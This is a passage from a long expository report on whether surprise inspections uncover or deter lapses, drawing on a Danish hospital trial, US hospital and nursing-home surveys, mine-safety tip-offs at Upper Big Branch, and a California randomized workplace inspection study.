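That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Sixteen thousand ratings sound like a lot, but they came from 23 hospitals, and ratings from the same hospital tend to resemble each other. The usual correction divides the number of ratings by

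1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of ratings per hospital, here about 700, and ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between hospitals. The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that ρ would be 0.01. In that case, their 16,202 ratings would have held as much information as about 2,000 independent ones. They found a ρ of 0.11, which brings the figure down to about 200. The plan gave the trial a 98 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent. The same calculation with a ρ of 0.11 gives a chance of roughly one in four.

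The interval that Ehlers and colleagues report is much narrower, extending 1.9 points either side of the estimate, where a ρ of 0.11 implies about 5. They calculated it by drawing 23 hospitals at random from the original 23, with repeats allowed, and estimating the difference each time. Only 78 of the 100 draws produced an estimate, and this method often understates uncertainty when there are so few hospitals. But adjusting for the 113 indicators should have removed some of the noise that the simple correction leaves in, so the real margin of error is probably between 1.9 and 5 points.

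If the published interval is right, the trial rules out a doubling of recorded non-compliance, but not a rise of about 70 per cent, from 3.5 to 6 per cent of ratings. With the wider margin, even the five-point rise that the researchers expected remains possible. Their best estimate, a rise of 0.6 points, is about 17 per cent more non-compliance than in the announced group. That is close to the result in Las Vegas, where kitchens inspected without notice received 21 per cent more demerits. The measures differ, but a trial of this size could easily miss an effect like the one in Las Vegas.

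Outright failures were over 40 per cent more common in the unannounced group. Ehlers and colleagues had too few low ratings to analyse each grade separately, and one or two bad hospitals could account for the difference, so this is only weak evidence that unannounced inspections are better at uncovering serious lapses.

### Whether the announced hospitals prepared

A larger trial run in the same way might still have found no difference, because the announced hospitals had little reason to stage compliance. The researchers had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues accept that managers who were tired of preparing for surveys may have chosen not to. They had heard rumours of this but could not confirm it in any region. Before the results were known, Simonsen and colleagues had suggested that announced hospitals might use the trial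 as a safe rehearsal and send their staff in unprepared. In either case the trial would have compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. The lack of stakes seems the study's most serious weakness, since hospitals stage compliance when they have something to lose.

The unannounced hospitals had agreed to a survey and expected it in about three months. Those that normally start preparing many months ahead might already have begun, which would also shrink the difference between the groups.

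Surveyors knew whether a visit was announced. The researchers told them as late as possible, but teams going to announced hospitals learned a week ahead so they could make arrangements. This knowledge could have biased the ratings, which involve judgement, and the surveyors worked for the accreditor whose methods the trial was testing. Some had expected the two groups of hospitals to differ and others had not, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. Pairing the surveyors at random should have limited it.

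Of the 113 indicators the surveyors scored, 102 concerned what staff did in practice, and only four concerned whether the hospital had written guidelines. The null result is therefore mostly not explained by a focus on paperwork, which a hospital can neither stage nor fix quickly. But practice can be hard to stage too. For example, whether doctors reacted in time to a test result last month is already on record when the surveyors arrive, whether or not the visit was announced.

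Other practices need no preparation. A nurse who sees surveyors on the ward can check a patient's identity with extra care even if the visit was unannounced. Surveyors observed both groups of hospitals while scoring them, so the trial could only detect the effect of preparing beforehand.

Surveyors also found few failings. About 96 per cent of their ratings in both groups were the top mark, a higher share than the researchers had expected even for the announced group. Ehlers and colleagues mention that the standards set a fairly low threshold, and that Denmark monitors its hospitals more closely than most rich countries do. In a country with worse hospitals or tougher standards, managers given notice would have more failings to hide.

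Six of the seven hospitals that refused to take part were in the Capital Region. Ehlers and colleagues think these hospitals declined because their next full survey was due right after the trial, not because their care was worse. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among the hospitals that took part, but hospitals willing to accept an extra inspection may not be typical.

Finally, the design could not measure deterrence, because every hospital expected an announced survey and so had no reason to keep its standards up all year in case of a surprise. The trial tested whether surprise improves detection on one occasion, and it provides only weak evidence that surprise does not.

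Simonsen and colleagues could find only one earlier test, from Australia. Organisations in two accreditation programmes got two days' notice and a list of the standards that surveyors would examine. Their ratings were worse than at their last fully announced survey, and the difference was just statistically significant (P = 0.044). More of them would have failed. But the surveys took place at different times, so other changes in the organisations may explain some of the drop.

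### Deaths while the surveyors are in the building

Researchers in the United States have measured what happens to patients when hospital staff know they are being watched. Most hospitals there qualify for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, through accreditation by a private body called the Joint Commission. It has surveyed hospitals without notice since 2006, so the hospitals the researchers studied could not arrange admissions or staffing around the survey date.

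Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, studied Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared the 244,787 admissions during survey weeks with 1,462,339 at the same hospitals in the three weeks before and three weeks after, and counted how many patients died within 30 days of admission. The two groups were similar in age, sex, reason for admission and procedures.

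Of patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, against 7.21 per cent of those admitted in other weeks. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.22. To check whether chance could explain this, Barnett and colleagues shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times and measured the change in mortality each time. The real drop was larger than 99.5 per cent of those changes.

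The drop was larger in major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. The adjusted difference was 0.38 percentage points, or about 6 per cent of the usual death rate, with a wide interval of 0.03 to 0.74. *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article by Miller, reports the researchers' explanation that teaching hospitals have more staff and resources and have traditionally prepared hard for accreditation.

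A difference of 0.12 percentage points is one death in about 830 admissions. Over the whole study, that is roughly 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted in survey weeks, with a confidence interval from about 25 to about 540.

The researchers do not know what staff did differently. Admissions, length of stay, the rate of deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital and two standard measures of patient safety did not change, and neither did the rate of *Clostridium difficile* infection, which better handwashing should reduce. But the study could only just detect a change in overall deaths, which are fairly common among these patients, so it would probably have missed a similar proportional change in a much rarer event. Barnett and colleagues suggest that being observed made clinicians more careful in general, not only about the things on the surveyors' list. Barnett compares this to drivers slowing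 down when they see a police car. Jena had thought that surveys might well make care worse by distracting staff.

These results suggest two limits to surprise inspections. Surprise stops hospitals from preparing, but staff still know they are being watched once the surveyors arrive, and a survey that lasts several days gives them time to respond. The threat of a visit also did not make every week like a survey week, though it may have raised standards all year round. By 2008, hospitals had been expecting surveyors without notice for two years, and some patients still seem to have died who would have lived if someone had been watching.

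The study cannot show whether unannounced surveys save more lives than announced ones, because every survey in it was unannounced. *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the Joint Commission responded to the study by urging hospitals to work out what they do differently in survey weeks and do it all year.

### Why accreditors stopped making appointments

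The Joint Commission once relied almost entirely on announced surveys. In the late 1990s it visited each hospital every three years and checked it against more than 500 standards. Staff from the US health department's inspector general watched seven of these surveys. The resulting report, *The External Review of Hospital Quality* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 1999), described surveyors hurrying between scheduled sessions with little time to follow up a suspicion, and concluded that the surveys were unlikely to uncover poor care. Of the hospitals surveyed between May 1995 and June 1998, 99 per cent received one of just two of the five possible grades.

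The Joint Commission also made one-day random visits to about 5 per cent of hospitals. It called these visits unannounced but gave the hospitals 24 to 48 hours' notice. Soon after the inspector general's report, the commission said it would end that notice from January 2000, according to the trade article *Ding-dong! JCAHO calling* (1999). A critic quoted in *JCAHO's one concession* was unimpressed, because hospitals would still know the dates of the other 95 per cent of surveys.

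In March 2003 the commission's board decided to stop announcing those too. Hospital Peer Review's *JCAHO announces upcoming shift to unannounced surveys* quotes the executive in charge, Russell Massaro, who wanted hospitals to stop "ramping up" every three years and work on the standards continuously. He denied that the aim was to catch more failures and hoped surveyors would find nothing. The commission's stated aim was therefore deterrence more than detection. It also wanted to make accreditation more credible, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

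Moffett and Bohara (2005), in *Hospital Quality Oversight by The Joint Commission*, found evidence for the ramp-up in deaths at 453 American hospitals from 1995 to 1997, when surveys were still announced. They concluded that hospitals improved their care as an inspection approached and that the benefit began to fade afterwards. They did not assume that unannounced surveys would fix this, because hospitals without a date to prepare for might do less in advance and simply repair whatever the surveyors found. As in the worked example, this could happen if the penalty is too small.

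*The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* tracked a single hospital for longer and found the same pattern. Performance rose steeply before the survey, dropped just after it and then levelled off somewhat above where it had been before preparations began. The trend worsened after the survey in 48 per cent of the measures and improved in 4 per cent. Some of that worsening is unavoidable, because a hospital with nearly full marks has little room left to improve.

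Nobody has shown as clearly that the switch in 2006 changed hospitals' behaviour. Ehlers and colleagues looked for its effect in earlier studies of trends in hospital performance, but the results were unclear.

Australia moved more slowly. After a trial in 2017, hospitals could choose short-notice surveys from January 2019, and the surveys became compulsory in July 2023. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care says in *Short notice assessments* that the policy is meant to make results reflect day-to-day practice and reduce the time hospitals spend preparing. Australia adopted the policy before it had much evidence of the effects. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* sets out a plan to study how the policy affects hospitals' safety culture, which the Danish trial did not examine.

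### How much of a surprise

Hospitals in both countries can still narrow down the date. In the US, surveys take place 18 to 36 months apart, according to Miller. Yale New Haven Hospital's *The window is now open* told staff that surveyors might come from 1 September. Some smaller organisations, such as sleep centres and small home-care providers, get seven days' notice, according to The Joint Commission's *The Unannounced Survey Process Fact Sheet*. Pilots in 2004 and 2005 had shown that an unexpected visit could halt work at a very small practice.

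Australia's rules narrow the period further. A survey must begin at least four months before the hospital's current accreditation runs out, and more than six months but no more than four years after the last survey (Banks 2023, *Commencing short notice assessments*, a presentation for the Australian commission). Western Health (2023), a hospital group in Melbourne, told its staff to expect surveyors at any time between 1 July and 30 November that year, with 24 hours' notice.

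In practice, the notice was longer than that. Western Health's *NSQHS Accreditation Bulletin* (2023) explains that the call would come on a Thursday and the survey would start the following Monday, giving staff a Friday and a weekend to get ready. There were only 22 Mondays in the period, and if no call came on a Thursday, staff knew that no surveyors would come for at least another 11 days. Staff still had much less warning than they would with a date fixed a year ahead.

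### What hospitals say about the cost

Hospitals disagree about whether unannounced surveys create more work or less. The expected saving comes from ending the big push before each survey. *Transition to Short Notice Accreditation Assessments* (2023), from Albury Wodonga Health, another Australian health service, lists the removal of that burden among the main benefits. Comeau, a nurse at a Georgia hospital that took part in the American pilot, found that staff spent less effort on preparing documents and more on care, and could show surveyors what they did instead of reciting policies.

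The drawback of unannounced surveys is that somebody has to check compliance all the time. Patrice Spath, a consultant quoted by Hospital Peer Review, expected more work for the managers in charge of quality. Under the old system, a hospital that learned of a new standard in December and expected surveyors in July might not start on it until April. Hospitals could also "basically fudge it until three months before the survey" with standards that they thought useless. After the change, they would have to follow those standards every day. An accreditor should want this if the standards are good, but hospitals would waste effort on bad ones all year instead of for three months.

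Spath also thought that hospitals would lose a way of motivating staff, who used to prepare together and celebrate the score. An infection-control specialist in *JCAHO Update for Infection Control* had always learned something from the surveyors' visits and doubted that a surprise visit would leave room for teaching.

American hospitals could also qualify for Medicare through a different accreditor or a state inspection. *Unannounced JCAHO surveys mean more planning, not less* quotes a warning that surprise surveys might drive away hospitals already thinking of leaving the Joint Commission. An accreditor that depends on fees from the hospitals it inspects has to worry about losing them, unlike a public health department.

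Most of these are predictions from people with a stake in the outcome, made before the system changed. Simonsen and colleagues noted in 2015 that nobody had yet studied whether accreditation programmes were worth their cost, with or without notice. The Danish trial provides a little evidence on convenience. Its surveyors had no trouble finding the staff and records they needed on unannounced visits, and they reported that managers and staff reacted well. But the results were private and the hospitals had nothing to lose, which probably made the surprise visits easier to accept.

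## Nursing homes that can guess when the inspector will come

US nursing homes can predict their inspections more closely than US hospitals can, and researchers can see how they respond. Nearly every home takes money from Medicare or from Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. In return, it must accept regular inspections, also called surveys, and report from its payroll records how many staff worked each day, including days when no inspector was there.

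The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) contracts with state agencies to inspect nursing homes. A team of up to five inspectors spends about five days in a home and finds 5.5 violations on average, according to Gandhi and colleagues. Homes have much more to lose than the hospitals in the Danish trial, whose results stayed private. CMS publishes the findings, gives them more weight than anything else in a home's star rating, and can fine a home or stop paying for new residents.

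### How the rules create a window

State agencies must not tell homes when they are coming. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), anyone who tells a home the date of a standard survey in advance faces a penalty of up to $2,000, and CMS must act against a state agency whose scheduling gives homes notice. But the state's choice of dates is limited, because it must survey each home within 15 months of its last survey and keep the statewide average interval to no more than 12 months. CMS's *Long Term Care*, a set of instructions to the states, sets slightly longer limits of 15.9 and 12.9 months.

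States therefore aim to survey each home nine to 15 months after its last survey, because intervals spread across that range average 12 months. CMS gave this explanation to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and reported it in *Nursing Homes* (2005). A state that can afford only one survey per home per year has little choice. If it surveys one home after three months, it has to leave three others until the 15-month deadline to keep the same average.

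If a state picks each home's date at random from the 26 weeks of the window, the home can work out its chance of a visit in the coming week by counting the weeks left.

| Weeks since the last survey | Weeks left before the deadline | Chance of a visit in the coming week | Chance if visits came at a constant random rate, once a year on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 0 | 1.9% |
| 39 | 26 | 3.8% | 1.9% |
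| 52 | 13 | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| 61 | 4 | 25% | 1.9% |
| 64 | 1 | 100% | 1.9% |

The home will not be inspected for the first nine months. After that, its chance of inspection at any given time is at least double what it would be if inspections were equally likely at all times. Real schedules are less regular, but Gandhi and colleagues found a similar pattern in national data. The chance of an inspection was close to zero at first and rose steeply after about week 35, and 74 per cent of inspections came 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one.

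### GAO's count of predictable surveys

In July 2003, GAO reported that homes could have predicted the timing of 34 per cent of their most recent surveys, down from 38 per cent of the previous ones. It counted a survey as predictable if it came within 15 days of the anniversary of the last one, or within a month of the 15-month limit. The share ranged from 10 per cent in Michigan to 83 per cent in Alabama and was above half in nine states.

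The rules alone could produce the national figure, even without careless scheduling. GAO's two bands cover about 61 of the 183 days in the window, so a state that chose every date in it at random would still have about a third of its surveys classed as predictable. Alabama's surveys were clearly more predictable than that, but for the country as a whole the main problem was the window itself.

Two years later GAO used a narrower definition, which counted only surveys within 15 days of the anniversary. On that measure, the predictable share rose from 13 per cent in 2002 to 14.5 per cent in 2005, with increases in 29 states. Both reports used data from the same month in 2002, so the difference between 34 per cent in the first and 13 per cent in the second comes entirely from the change in definition. That difference means about 21 per cent of surveys in 2002 fell close to the 15-month limit.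 An even spread would have put about 16 per cent there, so many states were probably running late.

Some states still fall far behind on inspections. A column in McKnight's, an industry trade publication, reports an average of 501 days between surveys in Massachusetts, or more than 16 months, with 357 days in one county and 768 in another. A home in a state that far behind can't use the deadline to predict when inspectors will come, but it may also go two years without an inspection.

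CMS had tried to make surveys harder to predict. From January 1999 it told states not to survey a home in the same month as the year before, and to start at least 10 per cent of surveys at weekends, early in the morning or late in the evening. The first instruction may even have made surveys easier to predict, since a home that knows about it can rule out one month. The second lets inspectors see homes at hours when they have fewer staff, but it doesn't hide the date.

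GAO had recommended a bigger change in 1998: splitting the survey into several visits over the year. CMS refused because it thought this would make surveys less effective and more expensive. In 2005, it told GAO that avoiding the anniversary while keeping to a 12-month average could require more surveys in the first nine months after a visit, and that states had no funding for those. CMS had also given the states scheduling software meant to make surveys less predictable, but the state officials GAO spoke to didn't know about that feature.

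GAO worried that homes could hide problems if they could predict inspections, but it did not measure how many did. It also reviewed 76 survey reports from homes with a history of harming residents. In 30 of them, inspectors had recorded evidence of actual harm, such as serious pressure sores or falls that broke bones, but had graded it as only potential harm. Less predictable inspections would not have corrected these grades, because the inspectors had already found the problems.

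### Staffing when the inspectors arrive

For years, CMS and the public relied on staffing figures that nursing homes reported themselves for a short period around the annual survey. *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) uses one year of payroll data instead, from April 2017 to March 2018. Staffing varied widely from day to day, fell at weekends and rose around surveys. It was also lower overall than the homes had reported. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), David Grabowski attributed this gap partly to self-reporting and partly to "abnormally high" staffing around the inspection, which returned to normal once inspectors left.

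Nursing homes probably don't bring in extra staff before inspectors arrive. Gandhi and colleagues got the start dates of surveys through a freedom of information request and found that staffing did not rise in the three weeks before a survey. It jumped on the first day and stayed up for about four days. The trade press described the rise as a spike in the two weeks around a visit, for instance in McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, which sounds as if homes knew the inspectors were coming. But the survey date that CMS publishes is the day the inspection ends, and surveys last about five days, so a rise that begins when the inspectors walk in appears to begin days earlier.

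The jump is also small on average. Their chart of total staffing shows a few extra minutes of care per resident per day, which in a home with 100 residents is roughly one extra worker for one shift a day. Some homes may add many more staff and others none.

Gandhi and colleagues think that homes call in extra staff to help the inspectors, who need people to show them round and answer questions. Some homes may also want the wards to look better staffed than they usually are. Keeping the date secret can't prevent this, because managers can call in staff as soon as the inspectors arrive. But inspectors can use payroll records to see how unusual that day's staffing is. Grabowski told McKnight's that he did not want homes penalized for adding staff, but that inspectors should know whether the staffing they see is typical.

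Homes also do slightly worse when they are inspected sooner than they would expect, which is further evidence that they don't know the exact date. Among inspections that came 45 to 65 weeks after the previous one, inspectors found only about 0.1 more violations when they came ten weeks earlier.

### The rest of the year

Huang and Hirth point out in a paper on daily nursing-home staffing that a survey can reveal a home's true quality if its timing is random, or if quality doesn't change from month to month. The timing isn't random because of the survey window. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether quality changes by following homes between surveys from 2017 to 2019.

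The researchers combined nine measures into a single index of effort. Seven measured staffing per resident, including total hours, registered nurses' hours, administrators' hours, overtime and weekend hours. The other two were the share of patients who were not physically restrained and the share who were not given antipsychotic drugs, which homes sometimes use to keep residents quiet. They then compared each home's effort with its own effort in weeks 21 to 30 after a survey, when another visit is least likely.

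Effort stayed above its mid-cycle level for about 20 weeks after a survey, fell to its lowest point, and then rose as the next survey approached. This pattern held for registered nurses, administrators, full-time staff and weekend shifts, but the use of physical restraints barely changed.

Staffing is high in the first 20 weeks after an inspection because inspectors may come back to check whether the home has corrected its violations. These follow-up visits give the clearest evidence that homes respond to the risk of inspection. Staffing was fairly high in the weeks before the last follow-up visit, spiked on the day itself, and fell below its earlier level as soon as the visit ended. Homes also increased effort sooner in states that inspect more often, and for-profit homes responded somewhat more than non-profit ones.

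Deaths followed the same cycle. Patients were most likely to survive the next four weeks when effort was high, soon after a survey or shortly before the next one. A rise of one standard deviation in effort was associated with 5.4 per cent lower mortality. Outside the survey week, effort varied over the cycle by only about 0.15 of a standard deviation, so the swing in mortality is under 1 per cent, though it applies to more than a million residents.

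Gandhi and colleagues tested whether homes admitted healthier patients at some points in the cycle, which could produce this pattern without any change in effort. They predicted each patient's survival from their age, diagnoses and hospital records before admission, and found that the predicted rate hardly changed over the cycle. The pattern was similar when they followed patients for up to a year, so homes were not merely delaying deaths by a few weeks. Nearly all of the effect was among patients in their first 90 days, who are often recovering from a hospital stay and are more likely to die. Long-term residents' survival changed very little.

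### What random timing would do

No state has tried random timing in a way that would test its effect directly, so Gandhi and colleagues estimated it with a model. In the model, a home chooses its effort each week, knowing how likely a visit is. Effort costs money, and changing it quickly costs more. If inspectors come, the home's result depends on its recent effort, which the model adds up as

s(w) = 0.75 e(w) + 0.25 s(w−1),

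where e(w) is effort in week w and s(w) is the accumulated effort that affects the inspection result. The researchers estimated the 0.25 from the violations that inspectors had found after longer and shorter gaps, with a standard error of 0.10. It means that effort in the week of the visit counts for 75 per cent of the result, the week before for 19 per cent, and all earlier weeks together for about 6 per cent. Most of what a home did last month has therefore stopped mattering by the time inspectors arrive, which is the condition under which the theory favours surprise.

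In the data, a small risk of inspection raises nursing homes' effort a good deal, but increasing an already high risk adds much less. Random timing that spreads the risk evenly over time should therefore produce more total effort than the same number of visits with the risk concentrated in a few months.

| Timing, with about one inspection a year | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
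|---|---|---|
| Current pattern | 886 | 56.3% |
| Constant random rate | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fixed date every 53 weeks | 771 | 56.3% |

The last column shows how much the regulator has reduced its uncertainty about a home's quality in an average week. Random timing saves 92 more lives a year than the current pattern, but it gives the regulator slightly less information because some homes wait longer between visits.

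The percentage difference between the rows is more reliable than the number of lives in each. Gandhi and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 841 to 930 lives for the current pattern, but it seems to leave out the uncertainty in their estimate of how effort affects survival. That estimate has a margin of about 30 per cent either way. An error in it would change every row by the same proportion, so random timing would still save about 10 per cent more lives than the current pattern.

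Extra inspections also seem to achieve more when homes can't predict them. The paper's introduction gives the advantage as 50 per cent, but its results imply about 9 per cent. Inspecting 25 per cent more often would save another 226 lives a year under the current pattern and another 247 under random timing.

Shi, a co-author, describes random timing as "essentially budget-neutral" in the Harris School of Public Policy's *How inspections shape life and death in US nursing homes*. The number of visits would stay the same, but some would come later than the law allows. If every home faced the same chance of a visit each week, with one every 53 weeks on average, about 29 per cent of the gaps between surveys would exceed the legal limit of 15 months, and about one in seven would exceed two years. A home that was neglecting its patients could by chance go uninspected for that long.

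If a state kept the weekly chance of a visit constant, obeyed the 15-month limit and averaged 12 months between surveys, that chance would be only about 0.7 per cent. Around 63 per cent of homes would then reach the final week without a survey and would know the inspectors were coming that week. To make timing much less predictable, the United States would have to relax the 15-month limit, at least for homes with good records, or pay for more surveys in the first nine months.

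## Workplaces and mines where tipping off an inspected firm is a crime

US nursing homes can roughly predict when surveyors will come, but nobody may tell them the date. US workplace law has a similar ban and adds a possible prison sentence. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces, anyone who gives advance notice of an inspection without authority faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both, according to OSHA's *Section 17*.

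OSHA's regulations let the agency authorise advance notice when danger is imminent and the employer should remove it at once, when the inspection has to take place after hours or needs special preparation, and when the right people might otherwise be absent. The agency can also authorise notice whenever the local director thinks it would make the inspection more thorough. This last exception is broad, so in practice the agency decides whether to give notice. OSHA (1971) normally limits the warning to 24 hours.

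The Mine Act of 1977 is stricter. It forbids advance notice to "any person", except that health officials may give notice when they visit mines to gather information rather than enforce the rules (OpenJurist, *30 USC 813*). The maximum criminal penalty is the same as OSHA's (OpenJurist, *30 USC 820*). The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects mines, can also seek civil penalties from the company and from managers who knowingly allowed a tip-off, according to International Coal News. Doran and Lopez (2022), in *What qualifies as 'advance notice' under the Mine Act?*, trace the ban to the years before 1977, when people commonly phoned coal mines to say that inspectors were on their way.

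MSHA inspectors have read the ban very literally. In a case before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an inspector reached a plant at about four in the morning in March 2018, found the safety office empty and asked a control-room worker to find him an escort. The worker announced on the radio that MSHA needed an escort. The inspector cited the company for giving advance notice, though he judged that the breach had no likelihood of causing injury.

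Elsewhere, the usual starting point is Convention 81 of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards. The text in The World and Japan Database (1947) gives inspectors the right to enter any workplace they cover "without previous notice at any hour of the day or night". Inspectors should tell the employer when they arrive, unless they think this would harm their work, according to the copy in the National Library of New Zealand. This exception matters most at large sites, where news of an inspection can spread much faster than the inspector can move. These rules bind governments, while the private auditors whom retailers send to factories often announce their visits.

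### From the gate to the coal face

On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, which Massey Energy owned and ran through a subsidiary, Performance Coal Company. In MSHA's investigation report, *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion, April 5, 2010*, Page, Watkins and colleagues concluded that a badly maintained cutting machine had probably ignited a pocket of methane, and that coal dust then carried the explosion through the mine. Operators prevent such explosions by blowing enough air through the mine to clear the methane and by spreading rock dust, crushed stone that stops coal dust from burning. MSHA's inspectors check the airflow and the rock dust.

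Those inspectors came often and without notice. The law requires them to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year. In the five quarters before the explosion, they spent about 2,070 hours on these regular inspections at Upper Big Branch and made 40 extra spot visits because of the mine's methane.

Miners told the investigators that when an inspector drove onto the property, the guard at the gate alerted the mine by radio or phone. One dispatcher said this happened "every time". The miners said dispatchers then called the foremen underground, and several dispatchers said senior managers had ordered them to do so.

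The coal face where the explosion began was about 3.4 miles from one entrance and 4.4 miles from another, according to McAteer, Beall and colleagues (2011), in *Upper Big Branch*, the report of a panel that West Virginia's governor appointed. If a crew there got the call while the inspector was at the gate, he still had to prepare, go underground and travel that distance before he reached them.

In that time, crews hung the ventilation curtains more tightly and spread rock dust. Managers also sent more air to the section where the inspector was heading, which took air away from other sections where miners were working and could put them in danger. If a crew couldn't fix a hazard in time, its foreman stopped production, so the inspector saw none of the dust and gas that cutting coal produces. Page and colleagues concluded that inspectors "seldom saw the way the mine actually was operated".

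The visits were legally unannounced and followed no predictable schedule, but the company announced each one itself as soon as the inspector reached the gate. Keeping the date secret therefore does little good on a large site unless the inspector can also control the first few minutes after arriving. Nobody can estimate how much the warnings hid, as Makofske did for the Las Vegas kitchens, because no inspector saw the same section on the same day with and without a warning.

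### How much the warnings explain

Even with a phone call from the gate, the crews could not have hidden or fixed everything before the inspector arrived. Loose coal and coal dust had built up over weeks and months, and the company had given the job of spreading rock dust through the whole mine to a two-man crew working part-time. After the explosion, investigators took 1,353 dust samples in the affected area, and 90.5 per cent failed the legal standard for rock dust.

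Inspectors also missed the problem for other reasons. McAteer and colleagues found that state inspectors judged rock dust by eye. One who had been in the mine six days before the explosion remembered the dusting as "okay". Federal inspectors took samples, but the laboratory results usually came back two to three weeks later, when mining had already moved on.

MSHA also had plenty of evidence that the mine was dangerous. Its regular inspections produced about 570 citations and orders in those five quarters. In 2009 it issued 48 orders to withdraw miners from parts of the mine, nearly 19 times the national rate, according to McAteer and colleagues. MSHA said a computer error had kept the mine off a list for tougher treatment that October. The governor's panel blamed the company first but also concluded that MSHA had not used all its powers. A separate panel that reviewed MSHA's enforcement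 found that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it, according to KAZU's *Mine Safety Agency 'Could Have Prevented' Deadly Disaster* (2012).

Page and colleagues worked for MSHA, so they had some interest in stressing how the company had deceived the agency's inspectors. The testimony about the warnings is still strong, because guards, dispatchers, foremen and miners all described the same routine. How much difference the warnings made is uncertain. They probably hid poor airflow far better than they hid coal dust, and both the poor airflow and the dust contributed to the explosion.

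Weak penalties added to the problem. Between 2000 and 2009 MSHA proposed about $1.97 million in fines for violations at the mine. Massey routinely contested them and had paid only a third of the total by the time the governor's panel reported. Inspectors found hundreds of violations despite the warnings, but the company carried on as before, like the firm in the worked example that found the fine cheaper than complying.

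Inspectors didn't get an accurate picture from other sources either. The company's production and maintenance books listed hazards missing from its official safety records, but it didn't show inspectors those books. It reported a lost-time injury rate of 5.81 for 2009 on the industry's standard measure, against a national rate of 4.04, but MSHA's later audit put the true rate at 10.24. Miners could have called a hotline, but many feared losing their jobs, and MSHA had received no complaint about conditions underground since June 2006.

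### Convictions, and more tip-offs

The mine's head of security, Hughie Elbert Stover, told investigators that he would have fired any guard who gave advance notice of an inspection, but he had told the guards to give it. In October 2011 a federal jury convicted him of making false statements and of obstructing the investigation by having thousands of pages of security documents thrown away. He was sentenced to three years in prison and a $20,000 fine (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Mine Security Chief Sentenced to Three Years in Prison*, 2012). An appeals court upheld the conviction in December 2012 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Statement by U.S. Attorney Booth Goodwin*, 2012).

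Neither of Stover's crimes was the tip-off itself, which carried a maximum sentence of six months. Lying about the warnings exposed him to a far longer sentence. Prosecutors addressed the practice more directly in the case of Gary May, a superintendent at the mine, who admitted conspiring to give advance notice of inspections, falsify safety records and alter the ventilation before inspectors could see it.

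Tip-offs continued after the disaster. In March 2012, a U.S. Department of Labor news release described three in West Virginia in the previous two months. At one mine, a truck driver radioed a warning about inspectors who were responding to a complaint, but they still found 14 violations. At another, a dispatcher shut down the conveyor belts and, when the foreman called to ask why, said that an inspector was there. Joseph Main, the head of the Mine Safety and Health Administration, said that the penalties did not seem high enough to deter people.

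Three cases cannot show how common tip-offs were, since MSHA knew only about the ones it caught. Proving a tip-off can also take years. In April 2012, inspectors at a Kentucky mine were listening in on the mine phone when someone underground asked the dispatcher whether there was "company outside", and the dispatcher said yes. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, a judge threw out the citation because the exchange was ambiguous. The appeals court ruled for MSHA in May 2022, ten years after the call (U.S. Department of Labor, 2022).

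The inspectors in Kentucky caught the tip-off because they were already monitoring the phone. Monitoring phones looks more promising than raising the fine, because the offence is so hard to prove. Makofske's suggestion for casinos, to send several inspectors who start in different places, would also help, though even a large team would need time to reach the far end of a mine.

### What an inspection does compared with none

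Upper Big Branch had an unusually hostile operator, and a single disaster can't show what inspections achieve in ordinary workplaces. Better evidence comes from California, where the state's safety agency chose some of its inspections in high-risk industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen.

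Because workplaces were selected at random, the agency's suspicions did not bias the comparison. The researchers also used workers' compensation claims to count injuries, so their measure did not depend on what an inspector noticed or wrote down.

Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 16 per cent). The cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent (interval about 8 to 40 per cent). This second range is wide partly because a few very expensive injuries can change total costs a lot. The researchers found no evidence that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, had worse credit ratings or were more likely to close.

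**The study compares inspection with no inspection, so it doesn't measure the effect of advance notice.** California also restricts advance notice, so there was no announced group, and the figures don't show whether a call the day before would have made the fall in injuries smaller.

The study does show that an inspection can have effects that a firm could not have staged, because most of the days on which the researchers counted injuries came after the inspector had left. If an inspector makes a factory fit a guard to a saw, the guard prevents injuries whether or not the factory knew the inspector was coming. Notice would matter more for hazards that managers can remove for a day and then bring back, such as a blocked exit or a saw left unguarded so that workers can go faster.

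The 9.4 per cent is also only the effect of receiving an inspection, and does not include any deterrent effect of the threat of one. Workplaces in both groups knew that the agency could inspect them, and some of those it did not choose may have been safer for that reason.

### Air monitors with a published calendar

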